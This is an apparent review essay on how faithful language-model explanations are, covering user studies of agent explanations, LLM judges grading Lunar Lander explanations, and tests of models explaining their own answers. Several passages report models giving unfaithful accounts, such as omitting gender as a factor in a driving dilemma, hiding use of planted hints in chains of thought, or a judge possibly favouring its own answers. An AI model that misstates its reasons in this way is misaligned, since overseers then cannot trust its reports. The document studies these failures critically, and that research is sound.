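Zhang and colleagues recruited 29 participants, mainly university students, and showed them animations of agents in the search-and-rescue game. The participants did not know whether an agent was searching, rescuing or walking a fixed route. In one task, they predicted the agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. In a second task, they saw two explanations side by side and rated on a five-point scale which was more helpful.

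There were four kinds of explanation. A language model wrote one kind from the path through the decision tree that imitates the agent, and another from samples of the agent's states and actions. A template turned the path into text for the third kind, and a human expert wrote the fourth. The table compares the language model's path-based explanations with each of the other three kinds.

| Alternative | Odds of a correct prediction with the path-based explanation, relative to the alternative | Preference (r; positive values favour the path-based explanation) |
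|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14.2 times as high | |
| Written from samples of behaviour | 18.1 times as high | 0.06, not significant |
| Template | 4.0 times as high | 0.71 |
| Human expert | No significant difference | −0.41 |

Odds are the number of correct predictions for each wrong one. Someone who is right half the time has odds of 1, and multiplying those odds by 14.2 would make them right 93% of the time. The estimates are rough, and the 95% interval around 14.2 runs from about 6 to 33.

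The odds ratios in the table follow the paper's appendix. The main text assigns the same three numbers to different alternatives: 14.2 to the samples, 18.1 to the template and 4.0 to no explanation. The appendix is probably right. Participants made a prediction without help before every prediction with help, so the comparison with no explanation has the most data and should have the smallest standard error, and 14.2 has the smallest. Path-based explanations helped in both versions, but explanations written from samples would have made people much worse at predicting than no explanation in the main text's version, while they made little difference in the appendix's.

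The tutorial told participants to predict the next action "based on the explanation provided", so the task measures what a cooperative reader predicts from an explanation. Participants who distrusted an explanation would have disobeyed the instructions by ignoring it, so poor predictions don't necessarily mean that the explanation fooled anyone.

The result for the expert's explanations is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends on only 16 pairs in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and significance would have required a split of at least 13 to 3. The language model's explanations may have been as useful as the expert's, but a test this small could easily have missed a difference.

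Participants' preferences did not match how well the explanations helped them predict. They liked the explanations written from samples about as much as the path-based ones, although they predicted far better with the path-based ones. They clearly preferred the expert's explanations, which had no measurable advantage for prediction. If Zhang and colleagues had asked participants only which explanations were helpful, they would have found no reason to use the decision tree instead of samples.

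Participants had a good opportunity to notice the difference, because the animation in the comparison task continued after the action and showed what the agent did next. The tutorial demonstrated how to use this with an example in which the explanation says that the medic is going to rescue a victim, but the medic then walks past the victim. In interviews afterwards, some participants acknowledged that an explanation written from samples did not fit the agent's strategy, yet they had rated it as equally good or better. They reasoned that it could have been true of an agent with another policy.

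Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, since people get by with rough ideas of why other people and pets do things. This seems reasonable for someone who wants to stay out of a robot's way. But usefulness then has to be measured by what readers can do with an explanation, because readers here judged poorly whether it had helped them.

### Invented facts

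Participants also marked anything in an explanation that they thought was wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect invented facts, because marks were not significantly more common on explanations that contained one. The odds of a mark were 1.62 times as high for these explanations, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 10. The result is therefore consistent both with readers being good at spotting invented facts and with readers mostly marking explanations that contain none. The paper does not report what share of the invented facts participants missed.

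In the comparison task, participants were supposed to mark faulty reasoning as well as invented facts. A correct objection to an explanation's reasoning would count as a false alarm if all the explanation's facts were true.

Invented facts had no significant effect on how well participants predicted the next move, possibly because many of these facts were harmless. Suppose an explanation includes an invented victim in a distant room but is right that the engineer is heading east to an unexplored room. A reader who believes all of it will still predict the right move. Naming the wrong strategy hurts predictions more, even if every fact about the map is correct. A study of whether people notice wrong explanations should therefore count invented facts and wrong strategies separately.

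### Summaries of a whole policy

The participants above read about one action at a time, whereas *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) had a language model summarise an agent's overall behaviour. The agents unlock doors or avoid lava in small grid worlds. A program turns the observations and actions from 50 episodes into text, and GPT-4-turbo writes ten summaries from it. The researchers represent each summary as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, average the ten lists, and keep the summary whose list is fifth closest to the average. Summaries tend to be more specific the further they are from the average.

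Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered 81% of the points the students had made, and the students endorsed 82% of the language model's points, with half credit for partial matches. All the students who assessed one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". They could see what the agent did, but a video can't show whether a network responds to a wall in a neighbouring tile, so they had to judge claims about what the agent took into account by plausibility. Testing this claim would require removing the wall and running the agent again.

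In the user study, 192 people compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks video clips of important moments. Participants first watched a longer video of the agent, then rated both kinds of summary. The text summaries scored higher on every question, including accuracy, and 75.5% of participants preferred them. The average preference rating was 5.97 on a seven-point scale on which 4 meant no preference.

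Several participants said they liked the text because it gave reasons. One, who had noticed the agent turning at odd places, wrote, "The summary explains why." Another believed the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. These readers took a pattern in the agent's behaviour for the mechanism behind it. The agent was a trained neural network, and the language model had seen only descriptions of its behaviour. The rule about walls may describe that behaviour well, but no one had checked whether the network follows it.

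In a second task, people read a text summary of an agent or watched the clips, then tried to pick out that agent from three short videos. The task covered three agents: one that saw far ahead, one that saw only a 3 × 3 area, and one that acted at random. Both groups did better than guessing, and they did not differ significantly for any of the agents. The abstract says that text summaries "match or surpass" the clips in this task, but the results support only "match".

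For the agent with limited sight, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers than those who watched the clips, but not significantly more accurate. This added confidence could make an engineer less likely to check their answers.

People could succeed at this task even if the summary were unfaithful. If a summary describes an agent as picking up and dropping keys for no purpose, people can identify the random agent even if the rest of the summary is wrong. The study also never gave people a summary that the researchers knew to be false, so it can't show whether people would notice errors. The researchers could easily test this by showing some participants the far-sighted agent's video with the summary of the agent that saw only nearby tiles. If these participants still rated the summary as accurate, their ratings would reflect the writing more than the agent's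 behavior.

Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as summaries become more abstract and fluent. A reader can check "the agent fired the left engine because it was leaning right" against one moment of a flight, but "the agent takes the shortest route to the nearest key" covers hundreds of decisions, so a few exceptions in a video would hardly refute it.

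### Three judges and the experts

An LLM judge can have information that ordinary readers lack. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank explanations and gave it a correct one generated from the agent's hand-written rules. In the search-and-rescue game, GPT-4o ranked the path-based explanations first more often than those written from samples, but the participants' preferences did not show this difference. A trained network has no such rules, so the judge has to work without a correct explanation.

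Belouadah and colleagues tested judges under these harder conditions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each graded 198 Lunar Lander explanations for soundness and fidelity, on the same scale from 0 to 2 that the experts used. The judges received the state, the action, the engines' effects and the attribution. The final grade was the one most judges gave. If all three gave different grades, the explanation got the highest, a 2, which favours the explainer.

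The reported counts, precision and recall allow only one full table of the soundness grades.

| Experts' grade | Judges gave 0 | Judges gave 1 | Judges gave 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsound) | 25 | 6 | 7 | 38 |
| 1 (borderline) | 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 (sound) | 8 | 15 | 125 | 148 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 140 | 198 |

The judges matched the experts on 151 of the 198 explanations (76%), only three more than a judge would match by giving every explanation a 2 without reading it (148, or 75%). Three quarters of the explanations were sound, partly because the set included many that had been improved by search or training. In such a set, most of a judge's agreement with the experts comes from approving sound explanations.

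Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between the two sets of grades with the disagreement one would expect by chance. Belouadah and colleagues use a weighted version in which larger disagreements count for more:

κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The weight of a disagreement is the squared difference between the two grades, divided by 4, so being off by one grade counts as 0.25 and being off by two counts as 1. In the table, 32 explanations are off by one grade and 15 by two, for a total of 32 × 0.25 + 15 = 23. If the judges had assigned the same numbers of each grade at random, the expected total would be 61.6. Kappa is then 1 − 23/61.6 = 0.627, the value the paper reports. For fidelity, kappa is 0.611. The judge that always gives a 2 has a kappa of 0 because its disagreement with the experts equals the amount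 expected by chance.

The judges did worst on borderline explanations, recognising one of 12 for soundness and three of 20 for fidelity. Of the 22 explanations they scored 1 for soundness, 15 were fully sound according to the experts, so a 1 from these judges is unreliable. They also missed a third of the 38 unsound explanations and gave full marks to seven.

Some of the disagreement may not come from errors by the judges. Experts may also disagree with each other about borderline cases, and without a figure for how often they did, we can't tell how close 0.627 is to the agreement between two people. The instructions also differed, because the experts looked for all the top features before giving a 2 in fidelity, whereas the judges were prompted to assess whether the explanation "closely reflects the agent's actual reasoning".

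### Where the higher figure comes from

The paper's abstract reports a kappa of 0.77, described as strong agreement, but doesn't specify the data used. The figure most likely comes from a second test, in which Belouadah and colleagues took correct explanations, introduced mistakes that language models often make, and added the results to the set. This raised the number of unsound explanations from 38 to 95. The judges caught 76 of them, or 80%, compared with 66% in the original set. If the other grades stayed the same, kappa for the enlarged set is 0.77.

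The unsound explanations added to balance the set must have been easier to catch than the original 38. The researchers conclude instead that judges are more reliable on a more balanced set, but recall on unsound explanations is calculated from those explanations alone, and the judges grade each one separately, so changing the balance can't improve it. If the judges' verdicts on the original 38 did not change, they caught 51 of the 57 added ones, or 89%, and gave only two of them full marks. A mistake that someone inserts into a good explanation may stand out from the text around it, whereas a language model that has misread the lander's tilt is more likely to write a whole explanation that fits its misreading.

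The lower figure better reflects how these judges handle mistakes that explainers actually make, because the higher one comes from a set in which 57 of 255 explanations were spoiled on purpose.

### What a judge's verdict is worth

How much a verdict can be trusted depends on how many of the explanations are wrong to begin with. In the original set, 89% of the explanations that the judges gave a 2 were sound. About 64% of LLaMA 3.1 70B's prompt-only explanations of the lander were unsound. If the same judges graded an explainer like that and made mistakes at the same rates, they would give a 2 to about 12 unsound and 30 sound explanations in every 100, so only 72% of the explanations given a 2 would be sound.

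With a very good explainer, most of the 0s that judges give would be false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 explanations were unsound and the rest fully sound, the judges would give a 0 to about 13 of the unsound ones and about 53 of the sound ones, so about four out of five 0s would be wrong. About seven unsound explanations would not get a 0.

The judges are more useful for comparing explainers, because many of their individual mistakes cancel out in an average. Across all 198 explanations, the judges' soundness grades averaged 1.53 and the experts' averaged 1.56. The judges also ranked the explainers similarly to the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for soundness, where 1 means the same order. But their average grade for each explainer differed from the experts' by a mean of 0.21. The experts found a gap of only 0.12 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B with a single prompt, so the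 judges could not reliably rank those two.

### Literal reading and fluent half-truths

Belouadah and colleagues examined the borderline explanations that the judges had misgraded and found two patterns. In one, the judges mistook differences in wording for differences in meaning. The prompt said that an engine "increases rightward movement", and judges rejected an explanation that said it "assists" rightward movement. They also treated "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". Human graders had no trouble with these phrases.

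In the other pattern, the judges gave a whole explanation full marks because a few of its statements were correct and well written. One explanation included the correct statement that the action reduced horizontal speed so that the lander would not overshoot the pad, but it also included the claim that the action "stabilizes rotation", with no description of how. The experts gave it a 1 because of the vague claim, and the judges gave it a 2. The judges also gave full marks for fidelity when an explanation named only some of the influential features.

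Together, these errors lower the scores of explainers that put the mechanics into their own words and raise the scores of those that copy phrases from the prompt and write smoothly. This is a particular concern if researchers use a judge to select explanations or train explainers, because the explanations will shift towards whatever the judge scores highly. Completeness would suffer most, since omissions that a judge overlooks do not lower the score.

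To check their diagnosis, the researchers edited the borderline explanations. They replaced the misunderstood words with the prompt's own terms and deleted the correct statements from explanations that had scored too high, leaving only the vague parts. The judges then graded 85% of the edited explanations correctly. The change of wording is good evidence that the judges had rejected explanations because they read them literally. The deletions are less informative, because they made the explanations worse and therefore easier to recognise as vague. The judges are still unreliable when an explanation mixes true and vague statements, as most real explanations do.

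Misunderstandings over wording largely disappeared when the judge and the explainer came from the same family of models, for example when an OpenAI model judged another OpenAI model. Belouadah and colleagues suggest giving such judges more weight, because they may better understand the phrasing of models in their own family. But a judge that is lenient towards familiar prose would also reject fewer of those models' explanations. To tell which is happening, one would have to compare how many unsound explanations same-family and outside judges catch. A same-family judge that understands the phrasing better should catch at least as many as an outside judge, while a lenient one would catch fewer.

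### GPT-5 as the judge of GPT-5

The same concern applies to the study of crashes in Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, in which Suntharamoorthy and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade its own explanations and those of two other models. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1 on most measures. The researchers warn readers comparing the models that a model may favour its own answers. This bias could account for GPT-5's small lead as easily as better explanations could.

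With the long prompts, GPT-5 graded its own explanations well below DeepSeek-R1's for following instructions, so it did not favour itself on everything. The human-written explanations should also have limited how much GPT-5's own account of why landers crash affected its grades for correctness. A constant bias towards its own answers would largely cancel out when the researchers compared GPT-5 with itself, as in the test with the disguised lander.

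One of the researchers read all 678 explanations and compared their own assessment with the scores from the judge, GPT-5, which gave six per explanation, or more than 4,000 in total. They found the judge mostly reliable, though too generous to very short answers when grading conciseness. The paper calls this review a "plausibility check" and gives no measure of agreement, since there was only one rater. It also doesn't say whether the rater formed an opinion before seeing the judge's score, and a reasonable-looking score may be easier to agree with when seen first. If two people had graded even 100 of the explanations without seeing GPT-5's scores, their grades would have given a figure comparable to the kappa for Lunar Lander.

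### Control systems outside the simulator

All the evidence above comes from simulations, in which people judged agents in grid worlds and language models graded explanations of a lander, of crashes and of moves in games. Belouadah and colleagues also list practical applications. Researchers have used language models to explain how a learning agent divides the capacity of a 6G mobile network, with different explanations for different kinds of user. They have also used them to explain the decisions of agents that manage online services. A driving system called HighwayLLM combines a trained driving agent with a language model that predicts the next points on the car's route and gives a reason for each prediction. The list includes no measurements of how faithful these explanations are.

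Belouadah and colleagues leave real-world uses of their tests to future work. They note that someone would first have to describe the system's mechanics and the agent's goals accurately, both for the explainer's prompt and for the graders. This is easy for a lander with three engines, but in a network or a chemical plant, the only people who know the mechanics well enough to grade an explanation may be the few engineers who would otherwise have to work out the agent's reasons themselves.

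The results from simulations may not predict how well experienced operators notice wrong explanations. An experienced operator knows the equipment far better than a student knows a search-and-rescue game after a short tutorial, and may spot a false statement about a valve at once. But this knowledge mainly helps with errors about the equipment. If an explanation describes the valve correctly but gives a sensible reason that was not the agent's, the operator has no more access to the agent's network than the students had. An operator could find such errors by using the explanation to predict the agent's next action, writing the prediction down, and then checking what the agent did. A control room that logs its agent's actions could collect these predictions during normal work, without running the agent on artificial states.

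## When the agent is itself a language model

A lander's network cannot describe what it does, so another system has to explain it. When the agent is a language model, we can ask it for its own reasons. It might explain itself better than another system could, because the same network chooses the answer and writes the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt this, since a model produces an explanation the same way as any other text and has no record of how it reached its answer. Two studies from early 2026 tested self-explanations and reached very different conclusions.

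### Skills that models could not describe

In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026), researchers trained two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, on four tasks. The models had to answer in a single pass through the network, without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then asked them to justify their answers and, for every task except chess, to state the rules in a separate conversation. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given the correct rules and graded the replies.

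A reason therefore counted as wrong if it conflicted with the rules. This tests faithfulness only if the trained model uses those rules to reach its answers, and the write-up acknowledges that it might not.

The easiest task was to sort four to eight numbers in increasing order. Both models could usually justify their answers and state the rule, but they had the sorted list when they explained it, and increasing order is an easy rule to guess. The write-up gives one model's claim that it sorts by string length and then alphabetically as an example of a lapse. For whole numbers from 1 to 100, that procedure gives the right order, so a reader who believed the claim would predict every answer correctly. For example, 7 comes before 23 because it is shorter, and 23 comes before 41 because 2 comes before 4.

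The second task used two tables, one assigning numbers to Greek letters and the other assigning colours to numbers. If α is 9 and β is 4, the model has to subtract 4 from 9 and name the colour for 5. The instructions leave out the subtraction step. The tables change every time, so the model can't memorise the answers. A model that reliably names the right colour almost certainly computes the difference, and an explanation that omits this step is incomplete. The write-up discusses this task only in its general conclusion that the models could not give a correct reason.

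The researchers also tried a version with addition, in which the trained model often stated the right rule. They later found that the model had guessed the same rule about as often before training. Without that comparison, they would have mistaken its correct guesses for self-knowledge.

For the third task, the researchers invented a game called Hot Square Capture. Each player moves one piece a square at a time on a 4 × 4 board and can capture only from a "hot" square. Hot squares alternate with the others as on a chessboard. The models learned to play, but their explanations did not improve. The models typically invented rules, such as that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot. However, the researchers' full solution of the game has only 480 positions, so a network could learn a good move for each without any notion of hot squares. A model that learned this way would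 have no true rule to report, although the rule it invented would still be false.

Chess was the hardest task, and again the models' explanations did not improve as they learned to solve puzzles. Training was much longer than for the other tasks and damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, so they tended to answer any chess question with just a move. We therefore can't tell from the chess result whether the models had no access to their reasons or had lost the ability to discuss chess.

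### Explanations that help an observer

Mayne and colleagues used normalised gain to measure how much explanations improve predictions of a model's other answers. They took their questions from seven datasets, whose subjects included patients, employees, bank customers and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Except in the dilemmas, the new question differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models predicted the answer to the new question and were always given the original answer.

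GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, a normalised gain of 34.7% (9.55 of a possible 27.50 percentage points). Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. It also varied by subject, from an average of 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

Some explanations were misleading. In one dilemma, a car can crash into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier, explaining that a car should not swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, which suggests that gender influenced the choice, but neither model's explanation mentioned gender.

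Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The definition doesn't require that any predictor was right before reading the explanation, so these figures may include questions the predictors would have got wrong anyway.

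### Self-explanations and outside explanations

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
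| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, predictors did better at predicting a model's answers from its own explanations than from another model's, even when the other model was stronger. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, and Claude stressed her low salary for someone of her age and education. When the researchers changed her profile to show more years at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors got a model's new answer right when they read its own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

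But the average advantage is small. The other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Even in the GPT-5 family, where the difference was largest, a model's own explanation led to only about one more correct prediction per 100.

Much of the benefit of explanations may come from making the model's answer look settled. Without an explanation, predictors often expected the model to change its answer when it did not. When the model kept its answer, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a change in 35.4% of cases without explanations and 18.2% with them. Any well-argued case for the original answer could have this effect. Comparing explanations with a simple warning not to expect a change without good reason would show how much of the gain depends on what the explanation contains.

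Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that one can't get from a model's inputs and outputs, but their comparison doesn't establish this. The outside model was only explaining its own answer, which happened to match the first model's, and it had not seen how the first model answered other questions. An outside explainer with 50 of the first model's answers might well have closed a gap this small.

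The advantage may also come from similarity between models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, and predicted themselves no better than this similarity would suggest. A model's own explanation may help simply because no other model is as similar to the one being explained. Comparing it with explanations from a second model, trained the same way from different random starting weights, would help separate similarity from self-knowledge.

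### Why the results differ

The two studies can both be right because they judged explanations by different standards. The claim about sorting by length and then alphabetically counts as a mistake if the model has to name the rule it was trained on, but it would get a perfect score if the test were whether it helps an observer. An explanation can also help an observer on most questions while omitting a factor that decides a few of them, as gender apparently did in the dilemma.

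The tasks also differ in how easily the likely reasons can be put into words. A prompt about an employee lists her salary and her years at the company, so the model only has to pick out what mattered. A model playing Hot Square Capture has to describe a pattern that isn't named in its prompt. Some evidence suggests that this difference matters more than whether the model learned the skill in special training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the named features of a decision. The models reported those weights accurately, even though they, like the Hot Square Capture model, had been specially trained.

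Whether a model reasons in words before it acts seems to matter less. The researchers behind the four tasks also trained both models on Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning and let them reason freely before each move. The models learned the game but still could not state its rules, and gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know them. In Mayne and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's own explanations kept their advantage when its extended reasoning was switched off. However, the models in that study sometimes wrote the explanation before the answer, so the explanation could have influenced the answer it was supposed to explain.

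A written chain of thought is not necessarily faithful either. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answer always came first. The models followed this pattern but gave other reasons for their answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models in later tests used hints planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought. Mayne and colleagues consider such tests less useful now, because newer models seldom follow planted cues. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found unfaithful chains of thought when they looked for unexpected behaviour in response to ordinary prompts. For the Qwen 3 models, chains of thought also helped predictors less than the explanations written for users did, perhaps because the chains of thought were more than five times as long.

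Applying Mayne and colleagues' measure to Hot Square Capture would allow a direct comparison of the two studies. Predictors would see a position and the model's move, with or without the model's explanation, and then predict its move in a neighbouring position. If the invented rules made predictions worse, the models' explanations would have failed both tests.

### Training models to name what influenced them

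Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to make explanations more faithful by rewarding models for naming what had changed their answers. They inserted a random word or someone's opinion ("My teacher believes the answer is A") into a question and checked whether the answer changed. The model then explained its answer, and earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not.

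The score is the correlation between whether an insertion changes the model's answer and whether the model mentions the insertion. If insertions change the answer to 50 of 100 questions, and the model mentions them in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50, the correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 50² = 0.60. A model that always or never mentions the insertion gets no credit.

| Model and type of insertion tested | Before training | Trained on the same type | Trained on the other type | Trained on the same type, tested on new datasets |
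|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

Training helped considerably with new questions of the same kind, but less consistently with other datasets and types of insertion. Qwen did just as well with opinions in datasets it had never seen, but neither model did much better than chance with random words in those datasets. When models were trained on one type of insertion and tested on the other, the only clear improvement was Llama's 0.18 on random words after training on opinions. The paper's text reverses this result and suggests that random words teach a more general rule, but its own table shows that training Llama on random words left its score for opinions almost unchanged.

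The scores also depend on a crude check for whether an explanation mentions the insertion. In one example, the inserted word is "smilingly". Before training, Qwen's explanation discusses whether the person is smiling but gets no credit because it doesn't use that exact word. After training on opinions, Qwen writes much the same explanation but quotes "smilingly" and earns the reward. In another example, Llama answers that a character will want to make sure some directions are accurate, then explains that he won't worry about their accuracy. It still earns the reward because it happens to repeat the inserted word. Some of the improvement may therefore come from quoting the question more literally. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which may leave out other influences on the answer.

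Another problem is that training a model to explain its decisions also changes the model making them. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that their labels for which insertions matter come from the model before training, so some may be wrong afterwards. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports somewhat reassuring experiments, in which trained models described their current behaviour better than the behaviour recorded in their fixed training labels.

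Teaching a model to predict an influence on its answers appears easier than teaching it to explain that influence. Cheah and colleagues trained models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got better at this, but their explanations still left the insertion out. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar pattern across more varied cases. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour also improved on new kinds of prompts. Training them to write explanations had weaker and mixed results.

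### What this means for a separate control agent

A language model explaining a lander's actions is like the outside model in Mayne and colleagues' comparison. Explanations from outside models did nearly as well there as the models' own, but that is little reason to expect good explanations of landers. Language models learn from much the same text, so they would probably give similar reasons for why people leave their jobs. A lander's network learned by trial and error in a simulator, so what determines its actions may be quite unlike the reasons a language model would give for them.

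Replacing the lander's network with a language model might not produce better explanations. If the model were trained to fly without words, it might explain its flying as badly as the trained models explained Hot Square Capture. An outside explainer could do better because it could study recordings of the flights. A simple test would be to give a model that wasn't trained on Hot Square Capture a few hundred recorded games and ask it when a piece can capture. If it found the rule, that would show that an outside explainer can succeed where the trained models failed to describe their own play.

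Singh and colleagues note that a language model may be simulating its own computation when it predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider can. It can't simulate a separate agent's network, such as a lander's, because it doesn't contain that network. The nearest equivalent is to run the policy on edited states, as Kim and colleagues did in Crafter.

A control agent also cannot supply a rationale of its own. If the agent flies a lander, for example, the explainer can use feature attributions but has no rationale from the agent. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared feature attributions put into words with rationales that language models wrote for their own answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that the rationales were substantially more useful for predicting a model's other answers.

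Access to the agent's internal activity may not make up for this. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong language model three tools for reading the activations inside another language model. None of the tools improved its predictions of whether an edit to the prompt would change the other model's behaviour. The tools often revealed both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. A lander's network is much smaller and might be easier to read, but reading it could still reveal a feature without revealing that feature's effect.

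Cheah and colleagues' training method might suit control agents better than language models. One could edit the lander's tilt, check whether the network still fires the left engine, and reward the explainer for mentioning the tilt only if the edit changes that action. The labels would not go out of date, because training the explainer leaves the lander's network unchanged. But rewarding the mention of a feature would not be enough, since an explainer could correctly name the tilt and still be wrong about which way the agent was trying to tilt the lander.
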